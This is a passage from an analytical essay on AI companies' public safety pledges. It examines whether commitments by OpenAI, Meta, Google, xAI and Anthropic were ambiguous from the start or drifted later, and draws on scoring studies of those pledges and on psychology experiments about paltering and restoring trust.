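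Musk's lawsuit was mostly about a different founding promise, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer argued nobody had shown any such commitment. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

Meta used a similar term, "open source". In a public letter in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "Meta is committed to open source AI" and argued that open models were good for developers, Meta and the world. Many readers took this to mean that Meta would keep releasing the weights of its best models. Even the models it did release fit the term only loosely, because Meta withheld their training data and its license required the very largest technology companies to ask for permission.

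Zuckerberg had been more careful in a podcast interview that April, saying he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta made and that Meta would hold a model back if releasing it seemed irresponsible. The letter left out that qualification. In July 2025, he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A spokesperson said the company's position had not changed, because it had always trained both open and closed models. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, saying it hoped to open later versions.

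The spokesperson was right about the interview, so Meta did not breach a commitment, but its conduct drifted from releasing its flagship models to keeping one closed. An attentive reader might have foreseen this from Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, where he explained that Meta could afford to give models away because selling access to them wasn't its business. People who build on models that a company gives away should probably check whether its reason for doing so still applies.

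### "Release" and "frontier model"

In their White House pledges of July 2023, Google and OpenAI promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" within the scope of the agreement. The reports were to cover safety tests and the models' limitations. The pledge set no deadline, but most readers would expect each report to be published with the model, when people need it.

On 25 March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model. Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google released no safety report with the model. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the launch was "experimental" and that the company would publish a model card once the model became generally available. She also said Google had run safety tests.

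Alder's staff in the earlier example thought that giving a model to business partners was not a release. Google's reading is harder to defend because Google had given its model to the public. Calling a model experimental warns users that it may be unreliable, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who can misuse it. If the label were enough to postpone a report, a company could delay the report indefinitely by keeping the label.

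Google published a short model card on 16 April, three weeks after the launch, and critics complained that it didn't mention the company's own frontier safety framework. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the episode, and Google replied that it was honoring them. The White House text sets no deadline, so a late report doesn't clearly violate it. It is probably fairest to say that Google used a real ambiguity about timing and defended itself with an unconvincing reading of "release".

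OpenAI's case that spring was less clear-cut. It launched GPT-4.1 for software developers on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson explained that the model was "not a frontier model". The next day, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised that the company would keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release".

If "frontier" means the most capable models, OpenAI had reason not to count GPT-4.1 among them. Its reasoning models, such as o1, were better at hard problems, and its head of safety systems later said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, another reasoning model. But OpenAI's examples of releases for which it had published findings included GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small, cheap model that came out after o1. Anyone learning the meaning of "frontier model" from those examples could reasonably have expected a report on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI advertised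 as better than GPT-4o across the board.

The framework itself adds to the ambiguity. It requires public disclosure for "major deployments", which might well include a model sold to developers worldwide. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides. That is a sensible way to get a decision, but outsiders learn what "frontier model" covers only after a launch.

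This was an ambiguous commitment rather than a broken one. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published the results of its standard safety tests on a new web page, so the missing document delayed that information by about a month. Either company could have avoided the argument with a rule such as "We will publish a safety report on the day anyone outside the company can use a new model."

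### "20% of the compute we've secured to date"

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. "Compute" means computing power, in practice access to the specialized chips that train and run models. Alignment researchers need a lot of it for their experiments.

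OpenAI's pledge left several things open, including the total from which it would take the 20%. "To date" suggests the compute it had secured by July 2023, but "over the next four years" comes straight afterward, and the South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The Decoder read it more narrowly, as "today's secured computing power". Others dropped the qualification. Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* referred to 20% of the company's compute resources. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

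The timetable was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023, and its total capacity doubled every year after that. Over four years, all its chips would do 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units of work.

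| What the alignment researchers get | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all OpenAI's compute, including later purchases | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| A fifth of the chips it had in July 2023, for four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's work by those chips, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same amount, nearly all of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

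Under the most generous reading, the researchers get fifteen times as much as under the least generous. The second and third rows differ because "compute" can mean machines or the work they do. A fifth of OpenAI's machines would produce 20 units every year, while a fifth of a fixed quantity of work is 20 units in total. Spread evenly over four years, that total comes to 5 units a year, which by the fourth year would be about 0.6% of all the work done by the company's chips, far less than people imagine when they hear "20%".

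It was also unclear which teams would get the compute. OpenAI introduced the pledge and the new Superalignment team in the same sentence, but later in the announcement it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore count compute used by other teams toward the pledge.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Kahn's sources were anonymous. Five said that the shortage got worse after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, but another said the team had struggled from the beginning.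 Leike also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

On the first two readings, the team should have had 20 units in its first year. If the sources are right, OpenAI broke its pledge on those readings, unless other teams' alignment work made up the difference. On the last reading, OpenAI needed to provide only 1 unit, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so in principle it could still keep the pledge.

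That last reading is hard to take seriously. OpenAI wanted to solve the problem within four years, and compute that arrived mostly in the fourth year would be little help in meeting that goal. A company that planned to provide it late could also have told the team, when it asked for more chips, that its share was coming, but according to Kahn's source, the team never got a timetable.

The pledge also appeared in what was partly a job advertisement, which invited machine learning experts to apply even if they had never worked on alignment. Under Paley's rule, the pledge means what OpenAI expected those readers to think it meant. Some may have wrongly assumed that it included computing power OpenAI would buy later, and OpenAI can fairly answer them by pointing to the words "to date". But hardly any can have expected the team to get a tiny budget and be disbanded ten months later. On the available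 evidence, OpenAI appears to have broken the pledge, and the loose wording mainly made the breach harder to prove. OpenAI could refute this by publishing how much compute it has spent on superintelligence alignment since July 2023.

### "Adjust our requirements"

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, replacing the "medium" risk limit of 2023 with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. It also added a clause about competitors, writing in its announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

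OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements, which could mean raising or lowering them. Only the conditions that follow show that it meant lowering them, since it promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported more bluntly that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were divided about the new framework, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

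Under the framework's conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, publicly acknowledge its own change, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards that stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 40. OpenAI could lower its standard to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. Whether it may do so depends on the word "meaningfully", and OpenAI would decide how that word applies. It could argue that terrorists would use the rival's model anyway, so weakening its own safeguards would add little danger. A critic could answer that two models with weak safeguards are worse than one, because each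 company may catch people the other misses.

The clause is drift, because the 2023 limit was clear and the new one allows exceptions. OpenAI was more open about it than Anthropic had been six months earlier, when Anthropic left a similar clause off its list of notable changes. OpenAI included the clause in its announcement, under the mild heading "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". It must also announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should at least hear about it.

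The April 2025 wording lasted well into 2026. In May, OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Readers now have to consult both, and the newer document warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but two weeks later it was still linking to the April 2025 announcement.

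By then OpenAI had missed an expectation of its own. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model", meaning the Critical level, at which a model could create an unprecedented kind of threat. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks, and it rated the model under the existing framework. This did not breach a promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation. But people who were relying on OpenAI to write stricter rules for Critical models in advance did not get them in time.

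The old framework required OpenAI in this situation to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI's slowdown that August and its two-week training pause counted as a halt depends on what else continued during that time and on when OpenAI finished specifying the safeguards. The rule required OpenAI only to specify safeguards, which it could do quickly, although the framework elsewhere required the safeguards to work.

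OpenAI's newer language is no firmer. On 28 September, the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it did not say who would require it. It called full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, "an aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. This is a wish on the ladder of firmness, and OpenAI was fairly candid about that.

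### "Within three months" and "this week"

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, barely kept its promise to publish a safety framework, even though the promise had a deadline. A date should be harder to argue about than a word like "meaningfully". xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, so the framework was due by the Paris summit, and it published an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025, as the summit opened. But the draft would apply only to future models that xAI had not started developing, so it did not cover any existing model or Grok 3, which the company launched a week later.

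In the draft, xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. It missed that date without explanation, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late and six weeks after launching Grok 4.

xAI had written only that it "planned" to update the draft, so missing the date does not prove that it broke a promise. It may have intended to finish by May. But once it knew it would be late, it owed people who were waiting for the framework a short notice with a new date. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the task was not unusually hard.

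The same company had kept a much more exact pledge a year earlier. On Monday 11 March 2024, Musk announced that xAI would open-source its chatbot Grok "this week". On Sunday 17 March, xAI published the weights of Grok-1, the model behind the chatbot, under a license that let anyone use them, even commercially. Whether this counted as "open source" is debatable, because xAI did not publish the training data and the weights were from before the company tuned the model for conversation. But Musk had specified what xAI would release and when, so anyone with enough disk space could download the weights and confirm the release.

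Keeping this pledge was also easy. Musk had sued OpenAI less than two weeks earlier, accusing it of abandoning openness, so keeping Grok closed would have made him look foolish. Grok-1 was not among the best models, so xAI gave up less by releasing it. The release came six days after the announcement, which left little time for the company's interests to change, whereas OpenAI had given itself four years to deliver the compute.

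## How outsiders can tell early ambiguity from later drift

When a company disappoints people who trusted its pledge, its defenders tend to say the pledge was never that firm, while its critics accuse it of breaking it. These accounts imply different things about the past, so outsiders can often test them.

If a pledge was ambiguous from the start, people who read it in its first week should have disagreed about what it required. If it drifted, they should have agreed at first, and the text or the company's conduct should have changed later.

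A pledge can be ambiguous from the start and also drift later, as when a company promises thirty days of "thorough" testing and later cuts the testing to ten days. It helps to check each part of a pledge separately for ambiguity and drift.

A pledge can be ambiguous even when outsiders agree on what it means. Alder's candidates all understood "release" the same way, and only its staff read the word more narrowly. A survey of only the candidates would have made the pledge look clear and Alder's later conduct look like a breach. A survey therefore has to include people who use the company's own vocabulary.

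### Measuring disagreement

A researcher can ask several people, known as coders, to rate independently how binding a text is, for example on a scale from 0 (the company stays free to do as it likes) to 4 (it cannot depart from the text without breaking its word). The ratings below are invented. The last column gives the average difference in ratings across all pairs of coders.

| Text | Five ratings | Average | Average gap between two coders |
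|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge A | 0, 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Pledge B, first version | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Pledge B, later version | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Pledge A is ambiguous, because its coders disagree almost as much as five coders can (the maximum gap is 2.4). Pledge B drifted, because its coders agree about each version and the average rating falls by 3 points. If Pledge A's next version were rated 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, Pledge A would show both early ambiguity and later drift.

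The average alone would be misleading. Five ratings of 2 also average 2.0, but in that case everybody understands the pledge as half-firm, as with a policy the company may revise with notice.

Some of the gap may come from the coders rather than the text, since one person may rate everything harshly. Having the same coders rate a dozen pledges would reveal this. A single coder cannot detect ambiguity at all. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) worked alone to rate six arrangements for governing AI, including the companies' voluntary commitments, and called adding independent raters the most important next step. Rost points to the model of V-Dem, a project on democracy that collects expert ratings on hundreds of indicators and estimates how much the experts disagree.

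Hindsight is a bigger problem. A coder who knows that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026 will notice every escape clause in the 2023 text, and may rate it as looser than anyone did at the time. A coder who is angry about the change may rate it as stricter. To reduce this bias, researchers can remove company names and dates, shuffle the versions, and mix in pledges that companies kept. They can also ask coders afterward whether they recognized the text, since many people in the field would recognize Anthropic's.

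Coders also read more carefully than most audiences. One remedy is to give half of them only the summary or announcement and the other half the full document, including footnotes. If the summary gets 4s and the full text gets 1s, the pledge looks firm to people who read only the summary.

### Evidence from the time

Ratings made today are a substitute for knowing what people thought then, and several kinds of older evidence can supplement them.

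Archived versions of a policy are the easiest evidence to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions each of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August the wording was that it "may" do so. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and newly allowed the company to weigh a model's added risk against what competitors had already released.

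These edits look like drift in the text, but as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company may simplify a public document while tightening its internal practice, and some edits correct badly chosen thresholds. A complete changelog would help readers tell the difference. Anthropic's list of notable changes in 2024 left out the competitor clause, so outsiders should keep their own copies and compare them.

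Interpretations that people wrote down when a pledge was made are better evidence of what it conveyed than later ones. News reports on OpenAI's 20% compute pledge disagreed about what the 20% was a share of, which suggests the pledge was ambiguous from the start. But few people write down an interpretation they consider obvious, so the written record overrepresents people who were puzzled or annoyed. Journalists also copy one another, and five articles based on one press release provide roughly one independent interpretation.

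Comparing what a company told different audiences in the same month is especially useful. If it gave a recruit and an investor opposite assurances in the same week, drift cannot explain the difference. But these conversations are usually private, and people recall them later, often after the dispute has started. Assurances that seem opposite may also concern different things. For example, Gwern argued that Anthropic could train the best models without releasing them.

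A company's silence about a change is hard to interpret. The company may have hoped nobody would notice, or it may never have considered the old wording firm and so seen nothing to announce, as we would expect if the commitment was ambiguous from the start. An announcement is more informative, because a company that explains why it is giving up a commitment concedes that it had one.

A dispute over Anthropic's edits in spring 2025 shows that "announced" is a matter of degree. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of possibly abandoning one of its earliest promises as it launched Claude Opus 4. The essay notes that a web page did not explicitly highlight the change but linked to a redline (a copy with the edits marked) that did discuss it. Only a determined reader was likely to find the change.

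An edit to a pledge is more suspicious when it comes just before the pledge would bind, or just after it should have. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, launched in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final version of the framework, in August, no longer included the thresholds. Timing like this suggests that the company understood the old text as a constraint.

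An edit shortly before a launch can be a coincidence. If a company launches a major model every ninety days, an edit made on a random date has a one in nine chance of falling in the ten days before a launch. With monthly launches, the chance is one in three. An approaching threshold also often prompts staff to reread a rule and find its flaws.

Internal documents can reveal what the speakers meant when their public statements don't make it clear. OpenAI's founders, for instance, privately agreed on the less obvious meaning of "open". But most such documents come out through lawsuits, where each side picks the ones that help its case. An email also shows only what one person wanted colleagues to think at the time.

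Forecasts are the rarest kind of evidence and possibly the best. If people had written down in 2023 how likely they thought Anthropic was to pause when its policy required it, nobody would now have to reconstruct what they expected. A low forecast might reflect only distrust of the company, so forecasters should say separately what they think the pledge requires and what they think the company will do.

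People could still collect forecasts for some pledges. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Neither proposal defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Five coders could rate those statements now, before anyone knows how the companies will act on them.

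### Six explanations of the frontier episode

The LessWrong user who asked Anthropic employees about Moskovitz's belief also listed six explanations for it. The table's left column paraphrases them, and the right column suggests evidence that would support each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Gwern read too much into what Amodei told them | Others who heard the same words took them as a loose plan |
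| Amodei communicated poorly, in an understandable way that was still likely to confuse people | People misread him in all directions, including ones that hurt the company |
| He meant it and later changed his mind | Everyone heard about restraint before a certain date, and nobody after it |
| He chose open wording to reassure an important stakeholder without committing himself | People who wanted restraint heard restraint in the same month that others heard ambition |
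| He lied | Internal plans from the time already included frontier releases |
| He was deceiving or confusing himself | His private notes match what he told people, but his decisions do not |

Misreading, poor communication and deliberately open wording are forms of early ambiguity, while a change of mind is drift. A lie would look like drift to outsiders, even though the company's plan never changed, and self-deception could look like either early ambiguity or drift.

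Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether a company changed its mind or deliberately left its wording open, because the record contains no two conflicting accounts known to date from the same month.

The user argued that even poor communication is serious when a company is raising huge sums to build something dangerous. The user also thought it isn't very important to tell the explanations apart, because nearly all of them are reasons to be more skeptical of Amodei's other reassurances. That is a fair rule for how much to trust the next reassurance, but the explanations call for different precautions. Outsiders should ask a speaker who changes his mind whether last year's plan still holds, and ask one who prefers open wording for a written definition.

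### Weighing two pieces of evidence

The evidence is often mixed, and a short calculation with invented likelihoods can show how to combine it. Suppose a company has disappointed people, and an observer initially thinks early ambiguity and later drift are equally likely to be the main explanation.

An outsider learns that two recruits got conflicting assurances about an AI company's pledge in the same month. She puts the chance of this at 60% if the pledge was ambiguous from the start and 10% if it was clear at first and drifted later, which favors ambiguity 6 to 1. She then finds essays by the company's staff, written when the pledge was new, that call it binding. She thinks the chance of this was 30% under ambiguity and 90% under drift, which favors drift 3 to 1.

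Odds of ambiguity to drift = 1 × 6 × ⅓ = 2

Ambiguity is ahead 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

The result depends heavily on her judgment of the recruits. If they are recalling the conversations two years later, they might contradict each other even about a clear pledge. Raising that chance from 10% to 30% reduces the first ratio to 2 to 1 and makes the final odds 2 to 3, so drift is now more likely.

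She may also be counting some evidence twice. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, whichever explanation is true, knowing one piece of evidence wouldn't help her predict the other. If the employee who wrote the essays also gave one of the recruits the firmer assurance, both pieces partly reflect that employee's opinion.

### What the method shows about Anthropic's scaling policy

The argument over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer when split into two questions: what the policy required while it was in force, and whether Anthropic was free to replace it.

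The evidence favors later drift over early ambiguity in what the policy required. The 2023 text, Hubinger's essay that autumn and Anthropic's introduction to version 3.0 all describe a firm commitment. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing from memory in 2026, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. When he pressed them about the frontier episode, they almost always contrasted any vague promises about the frontier with the policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

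Nothing on this question resembles the two recruits with conflicting assurances, and Anthropic later weakened the text twice, in October 2024 and February 2026.

Readers seem to have disagreed from the start about whether Anthropic could replace the policy. In the same discussion, Karnofsky wrote that he would always have expected a completely new kind of policy to change drastically, and would never have agreed that only the details would change. The commenter who had questioned the employees wrote that many people had raised the worry that Anthropic could simply change the policy. The employees had told him at most that Anthropic would revise it as it learned more. A defender of the policy wrote that its conditions for pausing had been clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate issue.

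Anthropic's pause condition was clear at first and later drifted, but whether the policy was a promise or a revisable plan was ambiguous from the start. These are separate issues, so both sides can be partly right. Anthropic benefited from the ambiguity as long as nobody had to resolve it.

One commenter wrote that people had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and another highly doubted that most would have predicted the end of the pause pledge. These claims add little because both commenters, like Karnofsky, wrote after the event.

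Anthropic's actions also show less evidence of drift than its promises do. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, note that the rewrite did not lower any of Anthropic's existing safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post announcing the change, Karnofsky writes that binding commitments have proved harder to get right than he had thought, and that policies many people find frustratingly vague can have a huge impact in the right context. That is a reason to choose looser wording in future, which may explain why the promises changed, and it supports the view that the earlier wording was tighter.

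### What the scoring studies measure

Several groups have scored large numbers of AI companies' pledges. Their results could be mistaken for a count of broken promises, so it matters what each group scored.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | White House pledges, judged by what companies had published by the end of 2024 | The text of frontier safety frameworks | Safety practices up to 3 June 2026 |
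| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Rubric | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | 37 indicators in six areas, with letter grades |
| Lowest and highest | 13% (Apple), 83% (OpenAI) | 8% (Cohere), 34% (Anthropic) | F (Mistral), C+ (Anthropic) |
| Middle | Average 53% | Median 18% | Median D− |
| Agreement between coders | 75.6% before discussion | No figure given | Individual grades confidential |

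Wang and colleagues had two coders score every company on every indicator. The coders agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions often agree by chance. If each coder said yes about 53% of the time, chance alone would produce agreement on about half the decisions. The coders therefore agreed on about half of the remaining decisions, which is a more modest result than 75.6% suggests.

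A core source of their disagreements, according to Wang and colleagues, was the ambiguous wording of the pledges. Another was how much detail each company had published. So part of the disagreement on 117 decisions measures early ambiguity, although the study doesn't report how much.

A zero in this study means that the coders found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the pledge on public reporting, so a zero usually indicates missing disclosure rather than a broken pledge. Under the public reporting pledge, however, failing to publish breaks the pledge. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, missed two indicators there, for reporting its model's limitations and its appropriate uses.

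Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The study's summary gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits its other numbers. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average cannot be above 10 out of 48, or about 21%. But a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its most valuable files, so these scores are also the weakest evidence of conduct.

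High scores can be just as hard to interpret. Companies scored 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make no such models passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The coders gave credit for any constructive step because nobody had defined what protecting children required.

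Stelling and colleagues instead compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they deliberately scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". Low scores therefore reflect unclear pledges and, more often, pledges that companies never made. For example, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits. A framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the standard is demanding but companies could get much closer to it.

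The study cannot show whether companies keep their pledges, and a careless company with a detailed document can outscore a careful one with a short document. It also has no equivalent of the five coders' gap. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored the ones on governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. That probably made the scores more consistent, but it discarded the evidence of ambiguity. The study discloses that the researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

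The Future of Life Institute index is the newest and broadest of these efforts. Seven experts graded what companies do as well as what they promise, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The published grades are averages, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C came from seven Cs or from a mix of As and Fs.

Its grades do not distinguish between breaking a pledge and never making one. On safety frameworks, DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F, although Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so, while DeepSeek had never signed. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D−, although only Z.ai had made the promise.

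The experts accused four companies of changing the terms of their pledges to pause, which is a claim about drift, but the grades don't measure drift separately. *Axios' AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the grades and the weakened pledges together, so a reader could mistake Anthropic's C+ for a measure of how many promises it had broken.

Asking companies directly can help show whether they failed to act or only failed to disclose what they did. When a journalist from *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original White House signatories in 2024 what they had done, six replied. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index answered its survey. These answers are the companies' own accounts, but a company that answers a specific question puts a dated interpretation of its pledge on record.

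## What happens to trust when the gap is discovered

People who discover that a pledge meant less than they thought may trust the company less. How much less probably depends on whether they think the company was mistaken or dishonest. Psychologists have tested parts of this in the laboratory, mostly with strangers bargaining over small sums. The evidence about AI companies is mainly what their critics and employees have written.

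### How speakers and listeners judge paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In one experiment, 80 students each tried to sell imaginary land to a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial building than for housing, and the buyer planned to build commercially. When the student asked about those plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying that their firm had only ever developed housing.

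| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average price they would accept | Honesty rating after they learned the truth (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

In an experiment with 80 people, buyers who paltered, or misled sellers with true statements, did about as well as buyers who lied, and they did similar damage to trust once the sellers found out. None of the differences between the two was statistically significant, though an experiment this small could miss a moderate one. An online experiment with 155 people had similar results. Participants rated an honest buyer's trustworthiness at 3.5 out of 7, a palterer's at 2.5 and a liar's at 2.2.

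People who palter, or mislead others with true statements, judge themselves less harshly than the people they mislead do. Rogers and colleagues asked 258 people to imagine buying or selling a used car that had twice failed to start. In the scenario, the buyer asked about engine problems, and the seller replied that the car drove smoothly and had just started in freezing weather. People in the seller's role rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while people in the buyer's role gave the seller 2.5. The researchers may have widened this difference by telling buyers that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts.

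In another experiment, 98 pairs negotiated over land by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while sellers rated it at 2.8. Sellers also gave buyers told to be honest a lower rating than those buyers gave themselves (4.6 against 6.1), perhaps because only about half of those buyers actually told the truth. The gap was 0.7 points larger with paltering, but this difference was not statistically significant. So speakers clearly judge their own honesty more kindly than their listeners do, but it is less clear that paltering widens the gap.

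People judge themselves more harshly for misleading someone who asked a direct question. In the last experiment, 255 people imagined misleading a buyer about a car's engine. They rated their own ethics at 2.7 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.4 if the buyer had not. In their abstract, Rogers and colleagues attribute this harsher judgment to the targets of paltering, but everyone in the experiment played the seller, so it doesn't show that a direct question widens the gap between speakers and listeners. It does suggest that recruiters will find it harder to excuse giving a candidate a misleading answer than putting a misleading sentence on a website.

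Francesca Gino, one of the study's co-authors, faces findings of data fraud in her other work. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page about where the study's data came from, Todd Rogers, Michael Norton and Maurice Schweitzer say she helped collect data only for the second pilot study. The fourth co-author, Richard Zeckhauser, answered that he did not know. In that pilot, 52% of 184 executives said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. Cautious readers can set aside that figure and the claim that experienced negotiators often palter. The six main experiments do not depend on that figure, though the co-authors' statements about who collected the data are their own accounts and not an audit.

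None of the six experiments tested what happens when a speaker does not correct a false belief, so they are better evidence about the recruiter's misleading answer than about Alder's decision to drop its footnote.

### Promises after a betrayal

A company that has disappointed people will often make new promises. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested whether such promises help restore trust. Its 262 participants played a seven-round game. In each round they received $6, which they could keep or pass to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was fictional, and returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants saw the partner's decision even in rounds when they kept their money.

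Half the participants also received lies before the first two rounds, such as a promise to return $12. Before the third round, participants received a new promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or neither.

Among participants who had lost out but had not been lied to, the new promise raised the share who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points. By the sixth round, the difference had shrunk to 7 points, which could be chance. It shrank because participants who received no new promise had by then also seen the partner behave well. Among participants who had been lied to, the new promise had almost no effect at first. The apology made no significant difference in either group.

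Trust recovered more slowly after a lie. In the sixth round, participants who had heard lies and no later message were 36 points less likely to pass their money than those who had heard nothing, even though the partner had treated both groups identically. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, which is too strong because their long-run estimate extrapolates from a game in which the partner had only a few rounds to make amends.

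On average, lying would have earned a real partner about $7 more over the first two rounds but about $10 less over the next four, so it paid only if the partner didn't expect to play for long.

These lies were explicit, and the partner broke its word within minutes. A company with an ambiguous pledge may keep more trust, because some people will accept that they misread it. But the participants couldn't leave, so they saw all of the partner's later good behavior, while a disillusioned engineer who takes a job elsewhere sees much less of the company's.

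### Apology, denial and silence

Whether an apology helps may depend on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 business students a video of a job interview. The recruiter had heard that the applicant, an accountant, had filed an incorrect tax return for a client, either because she didn't know the tax rules or on purpose, depending on the version. She either apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

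Apologizing generally worked better than denying when the accusation concerned her competence, and denying worked better when it concerned her integrity. This held for three of the five measures: how honest she seemed, whether participants would hire her, and how much responsibility they would give her. Kim and colleagues think people see one mistake as a lapse anyone might have, but see one dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character. Someone who apologizes for dishonesty therefore admits something that a promise to improve can't easily outweigh.

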